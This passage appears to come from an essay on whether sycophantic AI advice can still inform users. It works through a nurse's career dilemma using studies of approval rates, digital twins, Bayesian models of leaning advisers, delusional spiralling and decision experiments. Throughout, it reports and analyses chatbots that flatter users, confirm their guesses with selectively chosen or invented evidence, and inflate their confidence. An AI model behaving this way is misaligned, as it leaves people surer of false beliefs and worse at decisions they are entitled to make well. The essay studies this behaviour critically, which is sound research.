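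These experiments had no neutral adviser and no group without an adviser. The figures therefore measure only the difference between the effects of approval and criticism, and some of that difference may come from the critical model making people less sure of themselves. The experiments still show that a model can change people by reflecting their views back to them. The approving version left people surer of their own side, and its replies mentioned the other person's point of view less than a tenth of the time.

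Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%), and in those where users argued back (18%). In a stress test on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of the older Opus 4.6. The models in this study are now old.

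The 9% and the 87% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the problem has nearly gone. Cheng and colleagues counted all open approval among replies that took a side, including deserved approval, while Anthropic's grader checked for unwillingness to push back and praise out of proportion to merit. Anthropic was also judging its own product with its own model. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared its chatbot with 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

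Sycophancy scores also depend on details that have little to do with whether an assistant agrees with the user. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) took replies that people had written to Reddit posts and reworded them to engage more with the writer's view, while keeping their conclusions. The reworded replies scored higher on common measures of social sycophancy. Those measures differ from the endorsement rate, but the result gives reason not to treat a considerate tone as agreement. An assistant could kindly tell Ana that she is wrong about medical schools. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that the same model can also behave differently in its consumer app and in the interface that developers and most researchers use.

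Overall, the evidence indicates that models tend to side with the user, most strongly when they judge something the user has done and when the user argues. It doesn't support the idea that the user's opinion determines most of what a model writes.

### Predicting what a person would say

An AI could also reflect Ana by working out what she prefers, regardless of what she typed that evening. The closest tests of this involve "digital twins", language models that are given a lot of information about one real person and then try to answer questions as that person would. A twin's score means little unless we also know how accurate a guess based on traits such as age, sex and income would be, and how often people repeat their own answers when asked again.

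*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, updated November 2026) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, and the participants also filled in surveys and took part in experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted answers it had not seen from a long-running national survey of attitudes and circumstances. It got 72.8% right when given the interview and the person's other survey answers, but only 60.4% when given demographics alone. Always guessing the most common answer would have got 59.3% right. When participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. The simulations based on interviews and survey answers therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of demographic predictions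 and the participants' own consistency.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found a less encouraging result. They gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then compared the twins with the same people on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, luxury goods and sharing news. They scored how close each twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale would get 0.833.

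| What the guess is based on | Park and colleagues: survey answers matched | Peng and colleagues: closeness on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | – | 0.629 |
| Nothing about the person | 59.3% (commonest answer) | 0.734 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.746 |
| Full record of the person | 72.8% | 0.748 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | – |

In the new studies, adding the 500 answers to 14 demographic facts brought the twins' answers almost no closer to people's own, but it helped somewhat in ranking people. The average correlation between twins and humans, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.20 with the full record and 0.15 with demographics alone. Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve while closeness doesn't. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Demographic twins answer 3 for both. Full twins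 answer 3 and 5, which is the right order but still one point off for each person.

The two projects used different models and different scores, so their results can't be compared directly. The results probably also differ because the projects asked different kinds of questions. An interview about someone's life helps answer many survey questions about their attitudes and background, but it's a poorer guide to how they will react to something new. Park and colleagues estimate that the interview directly contains the answer to about one survey question in ten and gives grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

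Park and colleagues found a similar limit in their own study. Their participants played five games with real money, making choices such as how much to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the richest simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, while predicting the group average for everyone missed by 0.28. When people repeated the games, their own choices differed by 0.21. Having two hours of what people said about themselves did not help the model predict their choices in these games.

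Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that digital twins could reproduce a group's average effect but gave little information about which individuals differed from it. Newer models and fuller records improved some results, but not reliably.

A twin of Ana might therefore predict fairly well whether she trusts hospitals or thinks hard work pays off. Whether she in particular would be happier retraining is closer to the questions that twins answered badly, and none of these studies tested such a big decision. A personalised adviser would have to predict her answers more accurately before anyone could say that its advice came from her preferences. People also changed about a fifth of their own answers when retested within two weeks, which complicates the idea of reflecting a person accurately.

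### A mirror of the past

Even an assistant that knows nothing about Ana has learned from what millions of people wrote. The philosopher Shannon Vallor bases the book *The AI Mirror* (2024) on this fact, and describes AI as "built to conserve the patterns of the past" (quoted in Smith and Bakiner's 2025 review, also titled *The AI Mirror*). Vallor applies this description to language models and to systems that sort job applicants or advise on criminal sentences. All of these systems find patterns in records of what people have done and project them into the future.

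Vallor thinks people can't live that way. She draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea of autofabrication, that human beings have to make themselves. In *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, Lee (2025) describes the systems as facing backwards in time, while people can imagine and act on possibilities that past patterns don't contain. The danger is that people may mistake the machine's projection for an account of what is possible for them. If few nurses of 35 from poor towns have become doctors, a system that extends the pattern will treat Ana's wish as unlikely, and if she accepts this, she becomes another case of the pattern.

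Vallor adds that the mirror shows some people better than others, because not everyone's life got into the data. The twin studies offer some support for this. Peng and colleagues found their twins more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Park and colleagues found the same kind of gap in simulations based on demographics, but it shrank to less than three percentage points when the model had the interviews and surveys. So asking people about themselves seems to help when the training text represents them badly.

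The reply to Vallor is that looking back can be part of making oneself. Story (2024), in *Review of The AI Mirror*, points out that memoirs, rituals and history also show people images of themselves, and quotes the memoirist Mary Karr, who holds that people can't choose autonomously without understanding how they are "internally yanked around by stuff that came before". Ana, for example, has forgotten that she once wanted to study medicine. An assistant trained on thousands of accounts of teachers steering poor girls away from medical school could mention the pattern and ask whether anything like it happened to her. The assistant would be reflecting the collective past, and this might reduce the past's influence on her.

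Vallor could accept this. Her book recalls that Roman tradition pictured practical wisdom, Prudentia, as a woman holding a mirror to examine herself and learn from the past. She and Story disagree more about how people will use AI. Story expects them to learn its limits, as they did with photographs after Arthur Conan Doyle believed in faked pictures of fairies. Cheng and colleagues' preprint gives a small reason for doubt. After the live chat, 7% of people who had talked with the approving model spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who had talked with the critical one. By this rough measure, people were no better at recognizing the approving model's bias than the critical model's.

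### New proofs and new ways to live

A model trained on old text can do more than repeat it, so Vallor's claim should not be strengthened to say otherwise. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (2026). The conjecture had been open for more than 160 years, so the training text contained no proof for the model to copy. The proof may recombine older mathematics, but so does the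 work of human mathematicians.

The proof does little to show whether AI widens people's ideas of how to live. In mathematics, a system can try unusual approaches and keep whichever one passes a check, but no program can certify that becoming a doctor at 45 would be a good life for Ana. Without such a check, training has to rely on raters' approval or on principles written by a developer, and both may favour advice that already sounds sensible. A model that can produce an original proof may still give her the standard advice to save money and talk to doctors.

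AI assistance could go beyond what people already want and believe. Someone who asks for ten unusual ways to combine nursing with more say over treatment will probably get some she hadn't thought of. But she has to ask, and a person who has stopped imagining a different life is less likely to ask.

### Values and habits of the model's own

The twin studies also contain the best evidence here that a model's answers partly reflect the model itself. Peng and colleagues compared each twin, a model given five hundred facts about a person, with the same model given no personal information. On a scale from 0 to 1, the facts moved the twins' answers an average of 0.175 away from this default, but the answers were still an average of 0.252 away from the person's own. The twins' answers also varied less than human answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes.

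The twins' default answers were also slanted. Compared with the people they represented, the twins were more accepting of algorithms in hiring and found targeted advertising less intrusive. They were also more inclined to think that people can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's health care. Peng and colleagues could not determine whether this comes from the training text, from training on human approval or from the standing instructions a company gives its model. Several other models they tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, performed no better overall.

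Park and colleagues have more encouraging results on both points. When given the interviews and surveys, their simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the uninformed default 64% of the time, and they had almost no partisan lean. When given only demographics, they agreed with the default more often than with the person, 75% to 61%. When Ana opens a new chat and mentions her age and her job, the assistant's situation is much closer to the demographics-only case. Both studies asked models to imitate people rather than advise them, so they are only indirect evidence about advice. Still, if a model reverts to its default when asked to sound like a particular person, it probably also does so when nobody has asked it to sound like anyone.

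Some of the default is deliberate. To reduce sycophancy about relationships, Anthropic had Claude write two replies to each of a set of invented situations. A separate copy of Claude graded the replies by how well they followed the company's constitution, which describes how the model should behave. Under the constitution, Claude should be honest and respect the user's autonomy, among other things. Ana might well endorse those aims if she read the document, but she had no part in writing it. Training a model to rely less on the user's view means replacing that view with something else, which in this case the developer chose.

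### How much of the first premise survives

The premise that AI mainly reflects what people already want and believe is weakest as a claim about the individual user. What Ana types biases the verdict, sometimes badly, but most replies in Cheng and colleagues' study gave no clear verdict, and the bias varies too much between models and topics to be a fixed feature of AI advice. Today's models also have too little information about her for her unstated preferences to determine the answer. They can predict her general attitudes fairly well after a two-hour interview, but almost nobody gives a chatbot that much information before asking about a career.

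The premise that AI mainly reflects what people already want and believe is more plausible if "people" means people in general rather than each individual user. Human writing and human approval shape an AI system's default answer, and much of what different users receive is some version of that default. But "mainly" is still hard to establish, because the company's own principles also shape the answers and no study has measured how much.

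This is a problem for the reflection argument, which depends on the advice giving the person nothing new. Advice that reflects only Ana comes closest to that, but the evidence that AI systems give such advice is patchy. Advice that reflects everyone else is more common, and it can easily contain things Ana doesn't know, such as the age at which other people have entered medical school.

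## Can advice that leans towards your view still inform you?

The second premise of the reflection argument is that advice determined by what a person already wants and believes gives them nothing they lack. Current assistants lean towards the user's view, but other things also shape their answers, so the premise helps the argument only if it also covers advice that is partly determined in this way. For beliefs, we can check whether the premise holds for such advice by using probability theory to calculate exactly how far a biased answer should change someone's mind.

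### Three advisers

Suppose that on a better evening Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that retraining would suit her. She asks an adviser that answers only yes or no.

An honest adviser that is right 80% of the time answers yes in 80% of the cases where retraining would suit the person, and by mistake in 20% of the cases where it wouldn't. Before Ana asks, there is a 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 chance that retraining would suit her and she gets a yes. There is a 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 chance that it wouldn't suit her and she gets a yes anyway. After a yes, her belief should therefore rise to

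$$P(\text{suits} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.48}{0.48 + 0.08} = 0.86$$

The probability that retraining is right and the advice is no is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the probability that staying is right and the advice is no is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. After a no, her belief that retraining is right should therefore fall to 0.12 / 0.44 = 0.27. If she retrains after a yes and stays after a no, she makes the right choice with probability 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80.

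A pure echo answers yes because Ana leans towards yes, and it would do so whether or not retraining suited her. If she knows it is an echo, her confidence that retraining suits her stays at 0.6. If she mistakes it for the honest adviser, her confidence rises to 0.86 without any better grounds than before. Either way she retrains, and she is right 60% of the time, the same as if she had asked nobody.

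Suppose another adviser starts from the honest adviser's judgments but turns half of its noes into yeses. If retraining would suit Ana, it answers yes in 80% of cases plus half of the other 20%, which makes 90%. If retraining wouldn't suit her, it answers yes in 20% of cases plus half of the other 80%, which makes 60%. A yes should raise her probability that retraining would suit her to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.24) = 0.69, and a no should lower it to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.16) = 0.27. If she follows the advice, she chooses rightly with probability 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70.

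| Adviser | Belief after yes | Belief after no | Chance of choosing rightly | Chance of retraining by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Turns half its noes into yeses | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Pure echo, and she knows it | 0.60 | never happens | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A no from the leaning adviser is as strong evidence as a no from the honest one, because the lean removes half of the correct noes and half of the mistaken ones, which keeps their ratio the same. So if an assistant that usually agrees with Ana advises against something, she has good reason to stop and think.

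More generally, if the adviser turns a share *s* of its noes into yeses, Ana's chance of choosing rightly is 0.80 − 0.20*s*. Any flattery lowers her chance, but it falls to 0.60 only when *s* is 1. So the second premise holds only for a pure echo. A defender can reply that an adviser whose answers partly depend on the facts isn't "fixed" by her view, so the premise doesn't cover it. That seems fair, but then the first premise has to be that real assistants are pure echoes, and the evidence on sycophancy falls well short of showing that.

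The table assumes that Ana knows how far the adviser leans and allows for it. If she doesn't, the same advice can mislead her. Suppose she takes the leaning adviser for an honest one. After a yes, her belief rises to 0.86, although the answer only justifies 0.69. This error doesn't change her decision if she retrains whenever her belief is above 0.5, but it does if she would resign from a secure job only when she is at least 80% sure. At 0.69 she would stay and keep looking into retraining, while at 0.86 she would resign.

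### When the evidence comes from your own guess

The adviser that leans towards your view starts from an honest judgment and distorts it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers an adviser that instead picks its evidence to fit whatever the user has just guessed.

Their user is a perfect Bayesian, someone who always updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She has some evidence *d₀* and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p(h | d₀)*. She tells the chatbot a guess *h\**, and the more probable she thinks a hypothesis is, the more often she guesses it. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the guess and show her a new piece of data from the real world. The sycophantic one shows her data *d₁* of the kind she would see if her guess were true. She takes it for independent evidence and updates. Averaged over all the guesses she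 might make and all the data she might see, her new belief in *h* is

$$\sum_{d_1} \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\, p(h' \mid d_0)} \times \sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\, p(h^* \mid d_0) \;=\; p(h \mid d_0)$$

The fraction is Bayes's rule. The sum to its right is the overall chance that this chatbot shows her *d₁*. It equals the fraction's denominator, so the two cancel. This leaves *p(d₁ | h)* times *p(h | d₀)*, added up over all possible data. Because *p(d₁ | h)* adds up to one, the result is *p(h | d₀)*, the belief she started with.

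With Ana's numbers, she guesses "it suits me" 60% of the time and then sees favourable evidence with probability 0.8. The other 40% of the time she guesses the opposite and sees favourable evidence with probability 0.2. Overall, she sees favourable evidence 56% of the time, which raises her belief that it suits her to 0.86, and unfavourable evidence 44% of the time, which lowers it to 0.27. Weighted by how often each occurs, her average belief is 0.60.

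An unchanged average doesn't by itself count against a source. Anyone about to receive honest evidence should also expect their belief to stay the same on average, because if they expected it to shift, they should already have changed their mind. But if retraining wouldn't suit Ana, one answer from the honest adviser lowers her belief to 0.39 on average, and if it would suit her, one answer raises it to 0.74. The sycophantic source leaves the average at 0.60 in both cases, because what it shows her doesn't depend on the truth.

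Individuals move away from the average, though, because someone who keeps receiving evidence that fits a guess grows more certain of it. If 100 people started at 0.6 and consulted this source for long enough, about 60 would become nearly certain that retraining suited them and about 40 nearly certain that it didn't, whatever the truth. Their only mistake is to believe that the source is impartial, so this can happen to people who aren't vain or prone to wishful thinking.

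Batista and Griffiths then tried this on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed each player the numbers 2-4-6, which obey a hidden rule that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, the player guessed the rule, rated how likely the guess was to be right, and got another example. Most people guess something narrower, such as "numbers going up by two", and an example like 8-10-12 fits both the guess and the rule.

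When the chatbot drew its examples at random from a list of even numbers, 29.5% of players found the rule. Only 5.9% did with the default chatbot, which had no instructions about how to choose examples. The rate was a similar 8.4% with a chatbot told to confirm each guess, and 14.1% with one told to contradict each guess. Although players with the default chatbot rarely found the rule, their confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 between the first and final rounds, while the confidence of players given random examples fell by 56.8 points.

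Another group used a chatbot that praised the players' thinking but had no instructions about examples. In this group 11.8% found the rule, about six points more than in the default group, though a gap that size between groups of about a hundred could easily be chance. The choice of examples seems to matter more here than the praise.

The puzzle suits the theory unusually well because confirming examples are nearly useless when the true rule is broader than the guess. Ana could be in the same position if she believed that only people who go to medical school straight after leaving school become good doctors, and asked an assistant for examples. The assistant could name ten excellent doctors who did that, but these examples, though true, wouldn't help her find out whether people who start at 36 do just as well.

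More players dropped out of the random group than out of the others. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those with the confirming chatbot. This may have inflated the random group's result, but it can't explain a fivefold difference. A bigger limitation is that nobody played without a chatbot, so the experiment shows that the default chatbot was much worse than a source of random examples, but not whether it was worse than thinking alone.

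### Would it help to know?

Batista and Griffiths's users go wrong by trusting the source, so the obvious remedy is to tell them that it leans towards their view. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests this remedy in a simulation. It models delusional spiralling, in which long conversations with a chatbot leave someone very confident of an outlandish belief, such as that they have made a great mathematical discovery.

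The simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round:

1. She voices an opinion, choosing the claim she finds more probable more often.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up.
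4. She updates her belief and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false claim. With an impartial chatbot, almost none did. The rate was clearly higher even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached half when every reply was. A chatbot that made things up at random did less damage, because its errors didn't depend on what the user had just said.

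Banning falsehoods helped, but a chatbot that reported only true facts, choosing whichever best fitted the user's opinion, still produced more false certainty than an impartial chatbot.

The user was then given full knowledge of how such chatbots work. She didn't know how sycophantic this one was, but could work it out as she went along. False certainty became much rarer. When most replies were sycophantic, she noticed, stopped relying on the chatbot and stayed undecided. When between 10% and 50% were sycophantic, false certainty was still more common than with an impartial chatbot. She also found sycophancy harder to detect in a truthful but selective chatbot than in one that invented things.

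Someone who knows exactly how an adviser leans can still be misled, as the leaning adviser in the table shows. Ana's estimate of 0.69 after a yes was fully justified, but the lean raised her chance of retraining by mistake from 8% to 24%, because she got more yeses in cases where the honest answer was no. She can allow for the lean on average, but she can't tell which yeses would have been noes without it.

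The remaining risk to an informed user is small. By probability theory, someone who starts undecided and reads the evidence correctly will become 99% sure of something false in no more than about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the kinds of chatbot she might be facing. Chandra and colleagues accept that the risk can be slight but point out that even a tiny share of a billion users is a lot of people. Their simulated user also gets all her evidence from the chatbot, whereas Ana can ring a medical school. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) offers some support from real conversations. In chat logs of people with delusional beliefs, a model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted better than one with influence in only one direction. Such logs can't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

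Real people seem to benefit less from a warning than the simulated user did. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel, and it took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was. It didn't reliably change how willing they were to make amends or how right they thought they were, although the study can't rule out a small effect on the latter.

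The simulated user knows how the chatbot selects its replies and recalculates its beliefs after each one. Someone who reads a warning banner has much less information. To use the warning "it may agree with you when you are wrong", Ana would have to work out how much to discount a specific agreement. She may instead think a bit less of the assistant and still remember that it agreed with her.

Which answers users check can affect whether an AI leans towards their views. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its AI to look as reliable on a user's topic as it is on the topics the company advertises. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shading some answers towards what users already believe, even though it gains nothing from agreement itself. If users check all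 answers equally often, the company does best by having the AI exaggerate, because bold answers suggest a well-informed source. Truthful reporting is never the company's best policy in this model, so checking all answers equally doesn't make the AI truthful. But the model does suggest that Ana shouldn't reserve her scepticism for answers she dislikes.

### What happened to people's decisions

The largest test of how AI advice affects choices had a different result from what one might expect based on these models. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann gave 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30 standard economics tasks. The tasks included splitting money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, and deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most of them could affect how much participants were paid.

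For each task, people first said which way they were leaning. A random draw then determined whether they decided immediately, chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or chatted with one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning. Batista and Griffiths's experiment had no group that decided without a chat.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and it tended to agree with and flatter users in all 30 tasks. If people had taken what it said at face value, those leaning towards a high figure should have moved higher and those leaning towards a low figure should have moved lower.

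The chat brought the two groups' choices closer together. Without it, their final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how much people's choices in a task usually vary). The chat lowered the choices of people leaning high by 0.11 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning low by 0.10. Together, these shifts closed the gap by about a fifth, or 0.22 standard deviations when calculated from the unrounded figures. The convergence was at least marginally significant in ten tasks. Only one task, on what people would pay for coffee, showed marginally significant movement apart.

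An adviser can side with someone and still mention a consideration they had missed. In one conversation, a participant was leaning against putting much money into a fund shared with three strangers. The chatbot called the hesitation understandable and calculated that the participant would get back only 40 cents of each dollar they put in. But it also explained that the group would gain overall, and suggested contributing 40 to 50% as a compromise. The participant put in $1.61 of a possible $3.

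Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result. 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart, and only 10% expected as much convergence as actually occurred. The survey had asked about sycophancy just beforehand, which may have made the researchers more pessimistic.

The more sycophantic chatbot's flattery wasn't harmless. The share of supporting arguments rose from 62% to 77%, and the convergence disappeared, so people who used it ended up about as far apart as people who had no chat. In tasks without a correct answer, it also raised their confidence that they had chosen well by more than the ordinary chatbot did (0.20 against 0.13 standard deviations), though on average it didn't change their choices. This closely resembles Batista and Griffiths's finding that people became more certain without gaining anything to justify it.

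Users also rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) similarly found that people rated openly sycophantic assistants no higher than the default, but they found an assistant that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others. People may be content with roughly the amount of agreement they already get.

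### Information or discounting

Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the information in the chats. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Convergence was stronger in conversations where the chatbot stated more checkable facts or gave a larger share of opposing arguments, but it did not vary with the length of the chat or the number of questions the chatbot asked. These last comparisons are correlations, so they are only suggestive evidence of the cause.

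They add a model in which users expect flattery and subtract it. Two people start with different estimates of the same quantity, separated by a gap Δμ. The AI has a noisy signal of the right answer and shifts it by β towards whatever each person already thinks. Each person expects a shift of β̂, subtracts it, and gives what is left a weight *w* against their own estimate. The gap between them then changes by

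$$w\,[\,2(\beta - \hat{\beta}) - \Delta\mu\,]$$

Suppose Ana and a colleague are both estimating how much happier nurses like them become after retraining. Ana thinks +1 and the colleague −1, so the gap is 2, and each gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.25. If the AI shifts its answers by 0.5 towards each person's view and both expect this, the gap shrinks by 0.5, as it would with an unbiased adviser. If the AI shifts its answers by 1.5 when they expect 0.5, the gap doesn't change, which resembles the result with the more sycophantic chatbot. The gap widens only if the shift exceeds what they expect by even more.

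The formula also shows that people who start far apart can move closer together without discounting a mildly flattering adviser's answers, so convergence isn't proof of discounting. If both nurses naively expect no flattery and the AI shifts its answers by 0.5, the gap still shrinks by a quarter of a point.

Comparing regular users of AI with other people gives better evidence for discounting. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among people who used it less. The model predicts this difference if regular users have learned how agreeable chatbots are. But the researchers didn't assign how often people used AI, so regular users may just be better at getting useful facts out of a chatbot, or more inclined to follow its advice.

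That last possibility matters for autonomy because when people with opposite leanings move closer together, they may have learned the same facts, or the AI may have drawn both groups towards its own default. The improvement in tasks with correct answers suggests that people learned facts in those tasks. The other 23 tasks, such as deciding how much to give a stranger, have no correct answer, so we can't tell from convergence alone whether people made better decisions or only more similar ones.

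### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments made different comparisons. Batista and Griffiths measured how far a leaning adviser falls short of an unbiased source, while Conlon and Schwardmann measured how far it improves on no adviser. In Ana's example, the leaning adviser's 0.70 is below the 0.80 for an unbiased source but above the 0.60 for no adviser, so the same adviser can do badly in the first comparison and well in the second.

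Cheng and colleagues compared an approving AI only with a critical one in their experiments on quarrels. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral AI that laid out several perspectives without taking sides. Over three weeks of conversations about personal matters, people with the sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than those whose AI challenged them, but no more certain than those with the neutral one. In a separate test with 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more after a single conversation with the sycophantic AI than after one with the neutral AI. Both results strengthen the suspicion that criticism produced part of the difference Cheng and colleagues measured.

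| Study | Compared a default or sycophantic AI with | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Random examples | Finding a number rule; confidence | Fewer discoveries, more confidence |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | No chat | Choices in 30 tasks | Opposite-leaning people moved closer |
| Cheng and colleagues | A critical AI | Judgments about a quarrel | People felt more in the right |
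| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral AI | Certainty over three weeks | No detectable difference |
| Naveed and Fain | An AI that put accuracy first | Opinions on three policies | No detectable difference in how often people changed their minds |

The outcomes also differ. People's choices and their confidence in them can change separately, as they did with the more sycophantic chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Naveed and Fain found something similar when 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week. The accuracy-first assistant didn't detectably change how often people switched opinion, but it was more likely than the default to leave them less confident. With only about 50 people per assistant, the study could have missed modest changes of opinion. Experiments that measure only confidence will tend to make sycophancy look worse than those that measure only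 choices.

How much an AI can offer besides agreement depends on the task. A chatbot can work out a tax bill or the return on a shared fund from what the user tells it, and the result will often correct the user's leaning. In the number puzzle, the player needed an example that contradicted their guess, and the default chatbot rarely supplied one. In a quarrel, the AI didn't see what happened, usually hears only one side and can't ask the other person. If it takes the user's side, the reply may contain little else to learn from. Sycophancy should do the most harm where the AI has the least independent information. The findings so far fit this, though nobody has tested it directly.

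User awareness is the least settled of these differences. The models of Chandra and colleagues and of Conlon and Schwardmann both imply that a user who expects flattery is better off. The comparison of regular and occasional users supports this, but the warning banner result is evidence against it. These findings are consistent if people learn to allow for flattery through experience, for instance by noticing that an assistant also praised a plan that failed, rather than by reading a warning. An experiment could test this by giving some people several weeks of practice with feedback and others only the banner, but none of these studies did so.

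For beliefs, then, the second premise is false for the kind of advice most people get. A default assistant leans towards the user's view but still gives them information they didn't have. The lean leaves them with somewhat less accurate beliefs than neutral advice would, and the added confidence may do them more harm if they act on it.

### Decisions that take months

Ana's decision differs from any in these experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chatted for three minutes about a choice they had first seen moments before, with a few dollars at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may be more harmful where people's identity is involved, as it is in deciding whether to become a doctor at 35. Ana might also bring that question to an assistant dozens of times over a year.

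Repeated conversations could help or hurt. Between them, she would have time to ask doctors about their hours, look up entry requirements and notice where the assistant had been wrong. But she would also choose what to ask, and each conversation could start from a leaning that the previous one had strengthened, as in Chandra and colleagues' simulation. One finding suggests she might also look elsewhere less. In the work by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, participants who discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough than those who used the neutral AI.

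The longer studies don't settle this, because they measured other things. The three-week study included career decisions among its topics, but it recorded how people felt and what they intended to do. Its chatbot also kept no memory between conversations. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) followed people who had daily conversations with ChatGPT for 28 days and asked whom they would choose to talk to. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), an earlier study by Luettgau and colleagues did find that people said they had followed an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

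A proper test would recruit people who are considering a change like Ana's, randomly give them an ordinary assistant, a less agreeable one or none, and follow them for a year or more. Researchers could check whether participants had found out what medical schools require, what the training costs and how many people their age finish it. It would be harder to score whether each person had chosen rightly. Whether "retraining would suit me" is true depends partly on what Ana values, although the worked example treated it as simply true or false, like a claim about admissions.

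## Can advice that starts from your own values tell you something new?

An assistant that leans towards Ana's view can still correct her beliefs about medical schools, but it is less clear what it could teach her about her values. If she supplies the values and the assistant only works from them, its conclusions seem to have been hers from the start. The second premise of the reflection argument, that such advice gives her nothing she lacks, then seems true.

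But people don't know everything that follows from what they care about. The rules of chess determine whether a position is winning, but someone who knows the rules usually can't work out the answer. Ana may not know that some nurses can prescribe, or she may know it but never have connected it with her wish for a say in treatment. She can also be wrong about what she used to value. At seventeen she wanted to study medicine, but she now remembers never wanting to.

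### Reasoning from what you already want

Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, imagines someone who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle that he thinks is gin but is actually petrol. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but Williams says he doesn't, because his belief about the bottle is false. A person can also have a reason without knowing it, because they are missing a fact that would move them, given what they already care about. Williams adds that the fact has to be fairly close at hand. Otherwise we would say only that they would have a reason if they knew it.

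Williams calls everything that can motivate a person their subjective motivational set. It includes desires, but also loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and ways of judging things. He thinks someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from this set could motivate them to do it.

Deliberation here covers much more than finding the means to an end. Ana can use it to fit two desires together by putting them in order, such as working until her savings cover the fees and then studying. She can also use it to decide which of two conflicting desires matters more to her, or what would satisfy a vague desire. Williams's example of a vague desire is someone who wants an entertaining evening and has to work out what would be entertaining. Ana wants a say in her patients' treatment but has never asked herself whether that means prescribing, or only having the doctors listen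 to her on the ward round.

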